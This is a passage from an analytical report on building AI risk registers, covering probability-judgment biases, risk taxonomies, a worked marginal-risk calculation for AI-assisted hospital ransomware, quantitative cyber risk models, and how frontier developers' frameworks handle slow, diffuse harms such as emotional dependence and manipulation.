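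Here H is the description being judged, A is the alternative, and s is the support for each. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "a serious cyberattack" brings 20 units of support to mind and "no serious cyberattack" brings 80. The judged probability of an attack is 20 ÷ 100, or 20 per cent. If the question instead mentions "a serious cyberattack on a hospital, a power grid or anything else", and the three parts bring 12, 9 and 9 units to mind, the support for an attack rises to 30 and the judged probability to 30 ÷ 110, or about 27 per cent. Tversky and Koehler called listing the parts in this way unpacking. Unpacking the alternative lowers the judged probability of an attack.

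Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 junior doctors at Stanford. Half gave probabilities for two diagnoses and "none of the above", and put "none of the above" at 50 per cent on average. The other half saw a longer list with three more diagnoses, which the short list had covered under "none of the above". They gave those three and the new "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent. The probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31 per cent with the short list and 16 per cent with the long one.

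In another experiment, 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, ranging from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, so the average estimates should have added up to 100 per cent, but they added up to 164. The researchers also asked 149 medical students in Toronto to estimate the probability of one of only two outcomes. The averages were 78 per cent for surviving the hospital stay and 21 per cent for dying during it, a total of 99.

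Unpacking can also change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a patient with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20 per cent recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned four other possibilities, 32 per cent did.

The theory doesn't hold exactly. It predicts that the probabilities people give to two opposite outcomes add up to 100 per cent. They nearly did in Toronto, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. *Support Theory* also reports that unpacking has a weaker effect when people judge frequencies than when they judge probabilities. A company might therefore get answers that depend less on how finely it divides the risks by asking "in how many of 1,000 similar years would this happen?"

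None of these studies involved AI risks, but they give good reason to be careful with totals from long lists. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5 per cent likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. If the risks were independent and each had a 5 per cent probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 71 per cent. That figure would be hard to defend, because many of the risks probably share causes, and judging them one at a time may produce a higher total than judging AI catastrophe as a whole.

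Dividing risks more finely can make estimates better or worse. The students with the incomplete trees would have done better with more branches, but the Tel Aviv doctors gave four probabilities that couldn't all be right. Two companies with equally dangerous models could report quite different totals because one lists 12 risks and the other lists 60. Redelmeier and colleagues advise comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. A company could also ask one group to estimate the whole risk and another to estimate its parts, then find out why the answers differ.

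### Published ways of dividing AI risks

A company can borrow its divisions from an existing collection of risks. The largest is probably the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that is updated over time. One edition contains 1,612 risks taken from 65 existing taxonomies. The number of distinct risks is almost certainly much smaller, because many of them appear in more than one taxonomy.

The repository sorts its risks in two ways. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains, such as misinformation and misuse by malicious actors, then into 24 subdomains. Leaving aside the options for unclear cases, the causal taxonomy has eight combinations, or 192 when combined with the subdomains. None of these combinations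 specifies a target or a size of harm, so the repository works better as a checklist for finding gaps than as a finished register.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) proposes seven dimensions for describing risks and connects each to measures for managing them. This fits well with the rule for splitting risks, because risks that differ on one dimension often need different safeguards.

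| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Example of a matching measure |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate misuse or accident | Customer checks for misuse; analysis of causes for accidents |
| Competency | A model that succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful | Capability tests for the first |
| Entity | Human, AI or both | Ways to see what AI agents are doing |
| Polarity | One agent or several interacting | Maps of how agents interact |
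| Linearity | A direct chain of events or feedback loops | Analysis of the whole system for feedback loops |
| Reach | Harm to those involved or to third parties | Impact assessments |
| Order | Direct or knock-on effects | Evaluation in real-world use |

Chin applies the dimensions to six catastrophic risks, and the results give a good reason to split "loss of control" into sudden and gradual forms. The sudden form involves a single AI system and a direct chain of events, while the gradual form involves many systems and feedback loops. Testing one model at a time would therefore miss much of the gradual form.

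For other risks, the dimensions are too coarse. Chin gives CBRN weapons and cyber offence the same answers on six of the seven dimensions. They differ only on entity, which is "humans" for CBRN weapons and "variable" for cyber offence. A company that relied on the dimensions alone might merge the two risks, even though they need different defences, since updating software doesn't stop a biological virus.

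Some of Chin's classifications are also debatable. The detailed description of gradual loss of control lists competency and order as variable, but the summary table lists them as "competent" and "first-order". Chin classes the harm from CBRN weapons as mainly confined to those involved, yet most victims of an attack would be bystanders. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective. If one careful author can classify the same risk in two ways, several teams at a company will need written definitions to classify risks consistently.

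Chin also maps a pathway from hazard to event to consequence for each risk. In the biological example, developers release a biological design tool, and a malicious actor uses it to help design, produce and release an agent. Breaking the risk into stages makes it easier to see where to intervene. A company could limit the tool's abilities at the start, and a government could prepare for a pandemic at the end. If different people are responsible for those safeguards, the register may need to list an owner for each stage within a single entry. But each pathway covers only one scenario and has no probabilities, so readers can't tell how much of the total risk it represents.

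Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommend taxonomies to reduce blind spots and give people a shared picture of the risks. They also warn that a taxonomy may look misleadingly complete when little empirical data supports it, as Ziosi and colleagues report. The fault-tree experiments make this warning more convincing, since even mechanics didn't fully notice what was missing from a diagram of a car.

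A company can make gaps easier to see by keeping empty boxes in the register instead of deleting them. It should mark each one as "considered and ruled out", with a reason, or "not yet examined", so that readers can question the label.

### How much detail to publish

Attackers can also read a published register. A detailed biological or cyber scenario could show them which steps are hardest and where a model would help most. A register that gave the remaining risk for every route of access would show them which route had the weakest safeguards, even if it never described an attack.

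One remedy is to publish a coarse entry and link it to a detailed confidential one. For the hospital attack, an invented pair could look like this:

| Part | Public entry | Confidential entry |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The model can find flaws in hospital software, and anyone with a paid account can use it. | Which kinds of software and flaw, with full test results |
| Event | A criminal group may break into a hospital operator's network and lock its patient records. | Each step of the attack, and how much the model helps with it |
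| Consequence | Emergency patients would miss urgent treatment, and some could die. | Estimates for particular kinds of hospital |
| Safeguards | Request filters, identity checks and account monitoring | Known ways round each safeguard, and progress on fixing them |

The public entry still has a full cause, event and consequence, so a well-structured entry can be safe to publish. Secrecy is therefore a poor reason to publish only "cyber misuse". Biology needs more caution, because naming the step at which a model helps could itself help an attacker. The public entry might then include only the claim that the model could help someone with basic training to produce a dangerous agent.

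Secrecy also hurts defenders such as hospitals, which could use the confidential details to protect themselves. A developer should therefore share the relevant parts with them, and with a regulator or government body that can keep the details secure.

As with the threat scenarios that Meta withholds, outsiders who see only the public entry can't check whether the steps lead to the stated harm, whether the company has considered other routes, or whether its safeguards match the steps where the model helps most. They also can't be sure that the confidential entry exists. A company could also use security as a reason to hide an entry that is merely embarrassing.

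The company could narrow the gap by publishing a few harmless details about each entry: a permanent number, the date of its last review, the reason for withholding the rest, and the name of an outside reviewer who has read it. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the confidential text, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor could later use the code to confirm that the company hadn't rewritten the entry after an incident.

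The fingerprint would show that the text is unchanged, but only a reviewer with access and the right expertise could judge whether the analysis is any good. Publishing the number of detailed entries behind each public one would help even less, because a company could split one scenario into 40 entries without adding any analysis.

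## Linking each entry to measurements, safeguards and probabilities

A clear risk statement describes a specific event to watch for. To manage the risk, a company also has to decide how likely the event is, which test results call for action, and who has to act on them.

Campos and colleagues suggest six fields for each risk in an AI developer's register:

- **Risk owner:** the person responsible for managing the risk.
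- **Risk level:** the inherent and residual levels, for whichever of the company's models is riskiest.
- **Key risk indicators:** measurements that stand in for the risk, such as the share of hacking tasks a model can complete.
- **Mitigation status and key control indicators:** the safeguards, and measurements of how well they work, such as how often users get past the model's restrictions each month.
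- **Mapping:** how well the safeguards have to work at each level of the risk indicator, and the residual risk the company then expects.
- **Action plan:** what the company will do, by when, and with which people and money.

The mapping is the hardest field to fill in and probably the most useful. A company can list its test scores and its safeguards without deciding which safeguards a given score requires. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which a model that scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, needs a particular level of security to keep the risk of about $500 million in damage under 1 per cent a year. They acknowledge that companies can't yet establish such links reliably.

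As well as testing the model, the company should track risk indicators in the outside world, such as whether criminals are using language models more.

The list has no field for the risk statement. The register template in NIST IR 8286, a cybersecurity risk report from the US standards institute, has one, along with columns for likelihood, impact, response cost, owner and status. But the template has no column for the test result that should trigger a stronger safeguard. An AI developer would do well to combine the list and the template.

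### A calculation for the hospital attack

The hospital entry describes a criminal group that uses an AI model to break into a hospital operator's network and lock its patient records. To estimate the risk, the company can turn this statement into a simple risk model. The figures below are invented. A "serious outage" means one in which emergency patients miss urgent treatment.

1. Criminal groups make 40 attempts a year to lock a hospital operator's records.
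2. In 20 per cent of them, the criminals get useful help from the model. That is 8 attempts.
3. Of those 8, 15 per cent succeed, which gives 1.2 successful attacks a year.
4. Of the successful attacks, 10 per cent cause a serious outage, which gives 0.12 outages a year.

Without the model, only 5 per cent of the same 8 attempts would succeed, and they would cause 0.04 outages a year. The model therefore adds 0.08, or one serious outage every twelve and a half years. This is its marginal risk:

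*added outages = attempts × share helped × (success with help − success without) × share causing an outage*

*40 × 0.20 × (0.15 − 0.05) × 0.10 = 0.08*

The figure of 0.12 covers only the attempts that the model helps. The other 32 attempts cause another 0.16 outages a year, so hospitals face 0.28 in total, compared with 0.20 without the model. A company that gave 0.12 as the total would leave out more than half of the outages.

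The calculation also assumes that the model doesn't attract new attackers. If the model made attacks easy enough to prompt ten more attempts a year, all with its help, those attempts would add 0.15 outages a year, almost twice the original marginal risk. None of them would have happened without the model, so there is no baseline to subtract.

Each number has a different source, and different people can change it.

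| Number | Where an estimate could come from | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 attempts a year | Police and insurance records, which miss unreported attacks | Arrests; cheaper attacks that attract new groups |
| 20% get useful help | Testers posing as criminals; accounts the company has caught | The developer's filters, identity checks and monitoring |
| 15% succeed with help, 5% without | A trial on realistic networks, with and without the model | A more capable model; better hospital security |
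| 10% cause a serious outage | Records of past attacks | Offline copies of patient records |

A capability evaluation helps with only the third row, and only indirectly, because it measures performance on practice tasks. The number of attempts is the least certain value because nobody has measured it properly. Attackers publish little about their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

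The company can still use the risk model to compare safeguards. Suppose better filters halve the share of attempts that get useful help, from 20 to 10 per cent. The marginal risk falls from 0.08 to 0.04, and the total from 0.28 to 0.24. Now suppose hospitals instead keep offline copies that halve the share of successful attacks causing an outage. The marginal risk also falls to 0.04, but the total falls to 0.14, because the copies also protect against attackers who never used the AI model. A developer that looked only at its own marginal risk would consider the two measures equally good.

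This comparison doesn't depend on the number of attempts, which nobody has measured. With 400 attempts instead of 40, every result would be ten times as large and the offline copies would still prevent more outages. But the number of attempts matters a great deal when the company checks whether the risk is below a fixed limit.

### From a test result to a required safeguard

Suppose the company decides that its model may add no more than 0.05 serious outages a year. It can then use the formula to calculate how many attempts can get useful help at each level of capability without exceeding that limit.

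| Attacks that succeed with the model's help (risk indicator) | Increase over the unaided 5% | Largest share of attempts that may get useful help (control indicator) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 25% |
| 15% | 10 points | 12.5% |
| 25% | 20 points | 6.25% |

As a model becomes more helpful to people trying to misuse it, its safeguards have to stop more of their attempts. Campos and colleagues describe a three-way relationship in which setting any two of the risk limit, the risk indicator and the control indicator determines the third. A company that raises its capability threshold but leaves its safeguards unchanged has therefore accepted more risk.

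At present, 20 per cent of attempts get useful help, so the company in the example is over its limit. A complete row, again with invented details, could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and review | CYB-07, version 4, reviewed 1 September |
| Risk statement | The model can find flaws in hospital software that free tools miss, and anyone with a paid account can use it. As a result, a criminal group, directing the model at each stage, may break into a hospital operator's network and lock its patient records. Emergency patients would then miss urgent treatment, and some could die. |
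| Owner | Vice-president for product security |
| Inherent level | 0.24 added outages a year, if 60% of attempts got useful help |
| Residual level | 0.08 added outages a year |
| Limit | 0.05 added outages a year |
| Key risk indicators | Success rate in trials on simulated hospital networks: 15% with the model, 5% without. Police reports of AI use in hospital attacks, checked monthly. |
| Key control indicator | Testers posing as criminals get useful help in 20% of attempts. Required: 12.5% or less. |
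| Safeguard status | Request filter on for all accounts. Identity checks cover 70% of paid accounts. Monitoring last tested on 20 August. |
| Mapping | Trial success of 10%, 15% or 25% requires a control indicator of 25%, 12.5% or 6.25% |
| Action plan | Check all paid accounts by 30 November, using three engineers from the accounts team. Pause work on more capable versions until a retest meets the required level. |
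| Least certain number | 40 attempts a year (one analyst's estimate from press reports) |

The pause in the action plan follows Campos and colleagues' rule that a company must stop development if it can't make its safeguards strong enough. Without such a rule, the row would record that the risk is too high, but the company wouldn't have to act on it.

The control indicator is also only a proxy, because real criminals may be more persistent than paid testers or may share tricks that the testers don't know. The company should leave a margin for this, as the EU Code requires for its tiers.

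### Estimates as ranges

An estimate of 0.08 outages a year looks more exact than it is. If the true value of each of the four terms in the formula could be half or double the stated figure, the model could add anywhere from 0.005 outages a year, or one in 200 years, to 1.28 a year. Those extremes require all four errors to go in the same direction, which is unlikely, but the row should still give a range.

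Engineers have used probabilistic risk assessment for this problem for decades. They trace the sequences of failures that could lead to a disaster, such as damage to a reactor core, and estimate the probability of each step. The method became prominent during the Apollo programme and later spread to nuclear power and chemical plants. It works best when a system has well-understood parts with known failure rates, which an AI model doesn't have.

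*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which assessors start with a taxonomy of an AI system's "aspects", such as its capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances (roughly, what it can access and act on). They then trace pathways from these aspects to harm to society, and also work backwards from the harm to what would have to be true of the system. Working in both directions should catch some pathways that starting from a list of well-known attacks would miss.

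Assessors then place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card. In the hospital example, an assessor might record "between 0.01 and 0.1 added outages a year". This range is less precise than 0.08, but it more accurately reflects what the company knows. The drawback is that a safeguard could halve the risk without moving it into a lower band.

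### SaferAI's cyber risk models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most detailed published attempt to quantify AI misuse. Murray works at SaferAI, the research organisation where Campos and colleagues developed their framework. The paper models nine kinds of attack, including phishing by amateurs, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of infrastructure, and espionage by states.

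Each model estimates an expected annual loss in dollars by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. This is much like the hospital calculation, except that the researchers broke the chance of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. In the model, the attacker has to complete every step.

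Small improvements at each step of such a chain can greatly raise the chance of completing it. In a hypothetical example, an attacker with a 70 per cent chance of completing each of five steps has about a 17 per cent chance of completing them all. If AI raises each chance to 80 per cent, the overall chance almost doubles, to 33 per cent. A developer that tested one skill at a time might see five modest gains and miss their combined effect.

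The researchers first used past incidents and reports from security companies to estimate each factor for a world in which AI gave attackers negligible help. They then asked experts how the factors would change if attackers had a model that could complete particular tasks from Cybench or from BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. Experts judge only a few capability levels because asking about every possible score would take too long. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the general method, says researchers can later estimate the values between those levels.

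The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each factor and capability level, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their answers in an online workshop and then estimated again. For just one model, which covered ransomware against small companies, each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates per round.

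For the other eight models, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five security experts to estimate the values. A human expert checked the results for implausible values. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly drew a value for each factor from the estimated ranges and combined them to produce a range for the total loss.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline. The increase was largest for amateur phishing. No single factor explained most of the increase across the nine models. It came variously from more attackers, more attempts, a higher success rate and more damage per attack.

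In the other two models, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to reduce the expected loss, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which cut off some of the worst outcomes and lowered the average. The apparent reduction may therefore come largely from how the estimates were made.

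Only one model has estimates from both human and simulated experts, and comparing them gives more reason for caution. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. In some cases, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten. The human experts also made odd choices. One gave a figure a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

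Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They acknowledge that their risk models assume attackers have full access to an AI model's dangerous abilities and defenders don't adapt. They suggest that a later version could multiply the result by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. The 20 per cent in the hospital calculation is a factor of this kind. Without one, a company can't tell how much its filters reduce the risk.

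The models are also too coarse for the hospital entry. They group healthcare with banks as targets and measure only economic loss, so they would count a ransom payment but not a patient who missed treatment.

Their estimates for "current" AI are also out of date. OpenAI placed its Astra model at its Critical level for cybersecurity less than a year after the simulations. The researchers included a second setting, for a model that can reliably complete every benchmark task, and expected losses were higher there. But once models reach that point, the benchmark can't measure further improvement, and the company needs a new risk indicator.

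### Work since 2025

Two papers from 2026 share several authors and take the subject further. The first, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026), proposes using Bayesian networks to judge whether a cyber risk has crossed a limit. In a Bayesian network, each uncertain quantity is a node, and arrows show which quantities influence which. When new evidence such as a test result arrives, software updates the probability of everything connected to it.

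For the hospital attack, a node for the model's hacking skill could feed into both the chance of breaking in and the chance of avoiding detection. A single test result showing greater skill would then raise both. SaferAI also used Bayesian networks, but to model an attack step by step. Jackson and colleagues want to include more of the attack's context, such as defenders' countermeasures.

The networks become unwieldy as they grow. A node that depends on ten yes-or-no questions needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations of answers. Standard networks also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

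*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts. One of its main concerns is that most current risk models treat their estimates as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

Treating related uncertainties as independent can cause a large error. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals will make either 20 or 60 attempts with a new model, and that either 5 or 25 per cent will succeed, with the two values in each pair equally likely. If the number of attempts and the success rate are unrelated, the expected number of successes is 40 × 15 per cent, or 6. But a more capable model would probably raise both. If the two high values always occur together, and so do the two low ones, there will be either 15 successes or 1, so the expected number is 8.

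Many participants doubted that more detailed models would help while the data are so poor, because extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy. The workshop paper points out that any set of scenarios covers only part of the risk, so the totals are effectively lower bounds. These totals can help a company choose between safeguards, but they are a weak basis for claiming that a model is safe, which requires a cautious upper estimate.

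The paper suggests building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. If two models give different estimates of the annual damage, but in both of them identity checks prevent more of it than filters do, the company can act on that shared result.

Experts can also estimate risk for a whole domain at once. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause catastrophic harm (for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) over five years, first if current trends continued and then with pragmatic mitigations. The chance was at least 10 per cent for 18 risks on current trends, and still above 10 per cent for five with mitigations, including weapons and cyberattacks. These figures resemble inherent and residual risk and could help a government set priorities, but they don't help in deciding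 how strong a filter should be because they aren't linked to a particular cause or safeguard.

### What developers publish

Companies' public frameworks contain few numbers of this kind. Jackson and colleagues' January paper found that developers' cyber thresholds generally lack explicit probabilities, though some include other figures. Magic's threshold, for example, refers to a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure. An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

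Both figures measure how much a model helps. In the hospital calculation, they would inform the success rate or perhaps the number of attempts, but the other terms would still have no values. Some companies may have supplied those values privately in the estimates that the EU Code requires, but outsiders can't tell how many of these estimates are more than a word such as "moderate".

### How a risk matrix can mislead

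Many registers replace the calculation with a risk matrix, a grid that combines a likelihood band with a severity band. A matrix is quick to fill in and easy to read, but the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that it can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

Suppose a company calls a risk "unlikely" if its chance is 10 per cent a year or less, and "limited" if it would kill 100 people or fewer. Risk A has a 9 per cent chance of killing 90 people, and risk B has an 11 per cent chance of killing 5.

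| | Chance a year | Deaths | Expected deaths a year | Place in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 9% | 90 | 8.1 | Unlikely, limited |
| Risk B | 11% | 5 | 0.55 | Likely, limited |

The matrix ranks B above A, although A's expected death toll is almost 15 times as high. This happens because the two probabilities fall in different bands, while 5 deaths and 90 deaths fall in the same one. Narrower bands would make such mistakes smaller but wouldn't eliminate them.

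Ziosi and colleagues, citing Cox among others, warn that scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when used to compare different domains or allocate resources. A company can keep a matrix as a summary, as long as the row also contains the estimates behind each band and staff use those estimates to set priorities.

### Whether a full register creates false confidence

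A register with every field filled in can give managers an illusion of control. Extra columns make an entry look more carefully assessed, even if every number in it is a guess. Staff may spend their time updating the rows and assume that the risks are being managed.

Monitoring wasn't running on the model responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, so a register that listed "monitoring" as a safeguard would have given false reassurance. The hospital row gives the date when somebody last tested the monitoring, which is harder to fill in out of habit than the word "monitoring". Campos and colleagues also recommend that a chief risk officer who owns none of the risks should challenge those who do, and that outsiders should audit the measurements of how well the company protects its models from theft.

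The main argument for writing down uncertain numbers is that other people can correct them. Murray and colleagues published theirs partly so that experts could see exactly where they disagree. Two reviewers might both call the hospital risk "moderate" without noticing that one expects 15 per cent of assisted attacks to succeed and the other expects 30. With the calculation in front of them, they can see that changing this one number raises the marginal risk from 0.08 to 0.20, and that a trial could help settle which estimate is closer.

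Correction depends on evidence, however, and serious outages are too rare to provide much. If the total of 0.28 a year is right and outages happen independently, there is about a 25 per cent chance of seeing none in five years. If the true figure is half as high, the chance is about 50 per cent. Five years without a serious outage would therefore do little to show which figure is correct.

The earlier steps are easier to check. The same calculation predicts 2.8 successful attacks a year, or 14 in five years, most of which cause no serious outage. If hospitals reported only 7, the company would have good reason to suspect that an estimate was too high or that many attacks had gone unreported. An entry consisting only of "cyber misuse: moderate" would contain no prediction to compare with the reports.

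## Recording harms that build up slowly or have many causes

Some harms that AI may cause fit badly into a statement with one cause, one event and one consequence. These diffuse harms build up over months or years, or spread across millions of people, and several companies and institutions contribute to them. Hospitals can count ransomware attacks because each one has a date, a victim and an attacker, but diffuse harms have none of these.

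The harm from emotional dependence on chatbots builds up without a single event that a risk register could record. For example, a lonely person might talk to a chatbot for half an hour a night, then for three hours, and after a year have stopped seeing friends.

For large-scale manipulation, the cause is usually the difficult part to record. The standard template works well enough for a foreign state that runs thousands of false accounts before an election. It doesn't work when news feeds, advertisers and several companies' assistants each shift people's beliefs slightly over time, because no company can truthfully name its own model as the cause.

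A gradual loss of human influence is also hard to record because the baseline moves. Suppose a bank lets a model decide on loans, a ministry lets one draft regulations, and a newspaper lets one choose its front page. Each institution's decision to use a model may be sensible. An assessor who compares each year with the one before would find almost no change, and after ten years few people would remember how much these institutions once relied on human judgement.

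### Serious harm to 5,000 people without an incident

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's chatbot has 50 million users and seriously harms 1 in 10,000 of them each year, or 5,000 people, for example by deepening a depression until the person can no longer work. An explosion that injured that many people would lead to a public inquiry, but these cases would be spread across dozens of countries, and no doctor would see more than a few of them.

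Suppose that 8 in 10,000 of the chatbot's 50 million users would have become this ill without it, and that 9 in 10,000 become this ill with it. The chatbot then made the difference for 5,000 of the 45,000 people who became ill, but the company can't tell which 5,000. A study comparing users with similar non-users would need about 1.3 million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, so no ordinary test before release could find it.

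Whether the harm counts as severe depends on whether cases are counted across all companies or for each one separately. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes the death or grave injury of thousands of people, so 5,000 cases would meet it if serious mental illness counts as grave injury. But if those cases were spread evenly across five companies with 10 million users each, each company would be responsible for 1,000 and could argue that its own product fell short of "thousands". California's SB 53 would exclude the harm either way, because it doesn't arise from a single incident.

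### The criteria that decide which risks get an entry

A company can exclude a harm that builds up slowly or has many causes before anyone drafts an entry for it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the planning stage of risk management determines which kinds of impact the later stages emphasise. In their 2025 memo, they recommend that companies set explicit criteria for which risks are in scope, such as plausibility, severity, measurability and immediacy.

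OpenAI and Meta both publish such criteria. Meta has four, and OpenAI has five, which it says were partly informed by Meta's framework. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five. The last column of the table applies the criteria to emotional dependence, using the invented figures above.

| Criterion | OpenAI | Meta | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is an identifiable causal path to severe harm, enabled by frontier AI. | There is such a path, and testers can simulate at least one scenario along it. | Passes OpenAI's version. Meta's is harder, because testers can simulate a conversation but not a year of somebody's life. |
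| Measurable | Capability tests can closely track the potential for severe harm. | No separate criterion | Probably fails. The harm depends on the user and on months of use as well as on the model. |
| Severe (Meta: "catastrophic") | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects | Passes OpenAI's version if mental illness counts. Meta gives no number, so the answer is open. |
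| Net new | Existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce the outcome at that scale, for that cost or by that actor without frontier AI. | Nearly the same, but without general-purpose AI | Debatable. People already depended on games and social media, but not on a companion that answers them personally. |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. | Nearly the same | Fails. The harm is slow, and treatment or a change to the product would help many people. |

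A risk is excluded if it fails any one criterion, and the last criterion accounts for most exclusions. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms "may unfold gradually or be partially remediable", calls them serious, and handles them through safety processes outside the framework.

By contrast, a small change to Meta's "net new" criterion lets it cover harms that the whole industry causes. In version 1.1, Meta (2025) asked whether the outcome was already possible with existing tools and resources, so a harm that rival chatbots were already causing would not have counted as new. In version 2, Meta leaves general-purpose AI out of the comparison, so such a harm can still qualify.

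Slow harms might also qualify for an entry as "irremediable". OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement partly because it considers the risk "potentially irremediable". It describes that risk as a hard-to-track acceleration with hard-to-predict consequences, which is not much more definite than gradual loss of human influence. But anyone proposing an entry on this ground has to show in advance that nobody could reverse the harm, and the best evidence may arrive only when it's too late to act.

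A risk can also qualify through the combined harm of many incidents. Meta's outcome "Cyber 3" covers large-scale casualties or significant financial loss through fraud, extortion and scams, and one of its example capabilities is running tens of thousands of realistic false accounts. Each victim may lose only a modest sum, but the total makes the outcome catastrophic. Scams probably differ from dependence mainly in having a criminal and a moment when the money leaves the account. Meta has shown that it can add up small intentional harms, and it could do the same for unintentional ones.

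### Where OpenAI moved persuasion

Persuasion was a category in OpenAI's framework until version 2, in April 2025. OpenAI said it removed the category because persuasion risks didn't fit the new criteria. It didn't explain which criteria they failed, but it argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

*Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the change, lists the policies that would deal with persuasion instead: the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse, including influence operations. In the framework, OpenAI says it will keep studying its models' persuasive and relational capabilities, including their effects on emotional well-being. It also supports industry standards and state laws that help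 people trace where online content came from.

The same revision created a list of Research Categories, for which OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to this list but left persuasion off, so the framework doesn't commit OpenAI to developing a threat model or a test for persuasion.

The five criteria still apply. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the August post about the planned rewrite, describes changes to monitoring, alignment and security, but none to the criteria.

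According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency. Under that value, models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. This bears directly on manipulation and dependence, though OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new text.

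OpenAI now lists harmful manipulation as a risk again in its second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties. It is one of four systemic risks in the document, as the EU Code requires. OpenAI (2026) announced the framework on 28 May and described the older one as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

In the new document, OpenAI reports that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. The first three risks each have a table of three tiers, while manipulation has only a short paragraph that describes the approach as exploratory.

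That is a weak reason for having no tiers, because OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and published them anyway. However, the document is a public summary, and the full version sent to the EU's AI Office may contain more. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025.

OpenAI describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", with influence operations and election interference as examples. Unplanned dependence on a chatbot would probably not count. The EU Code could still require a company to consider such dependence, because Appendix 1 includes public mental health among its examples.

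In 2026, the AI Office's taskforce of signatories discussed scenarios for harmful manipulation. Shared scenarios would be useful because the companies have little else in common to work from. To cover slow manipulation as well as the election campaign, a scenario would have to specify a time period, the number of people affected and the contribution of other companies' products.

### The case for handling these harms elsewhere

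The exclusions have a reasonable defence. Testing before release suits a model that could help make a biological weapon, because one release could be disastrous. It is less suited to users' dependence on a product, which appears only after months of use and which the company can reduce with an update.

OpenAI similarly argues in its governance framework that many manipulation risks are best addressed by measures such as monitoring after release, rather than by testing the model beforehand. A laboratory persuasion test mainly shows that the model writes well, but monitoring can detect the traces an influence operation leaves in the accounts that run it.

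Another reason to keep a framework narrow is that attention is limited. OpenAI sets a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. In its 2025 framework, Meta wanted to concentrate on the most urgent outcomes and avoid spreading its efforts over many theoretical risks. If a framework covered harms as different as nerve agents and loneliness, the staff who test for nerve agents might well get less time and money.

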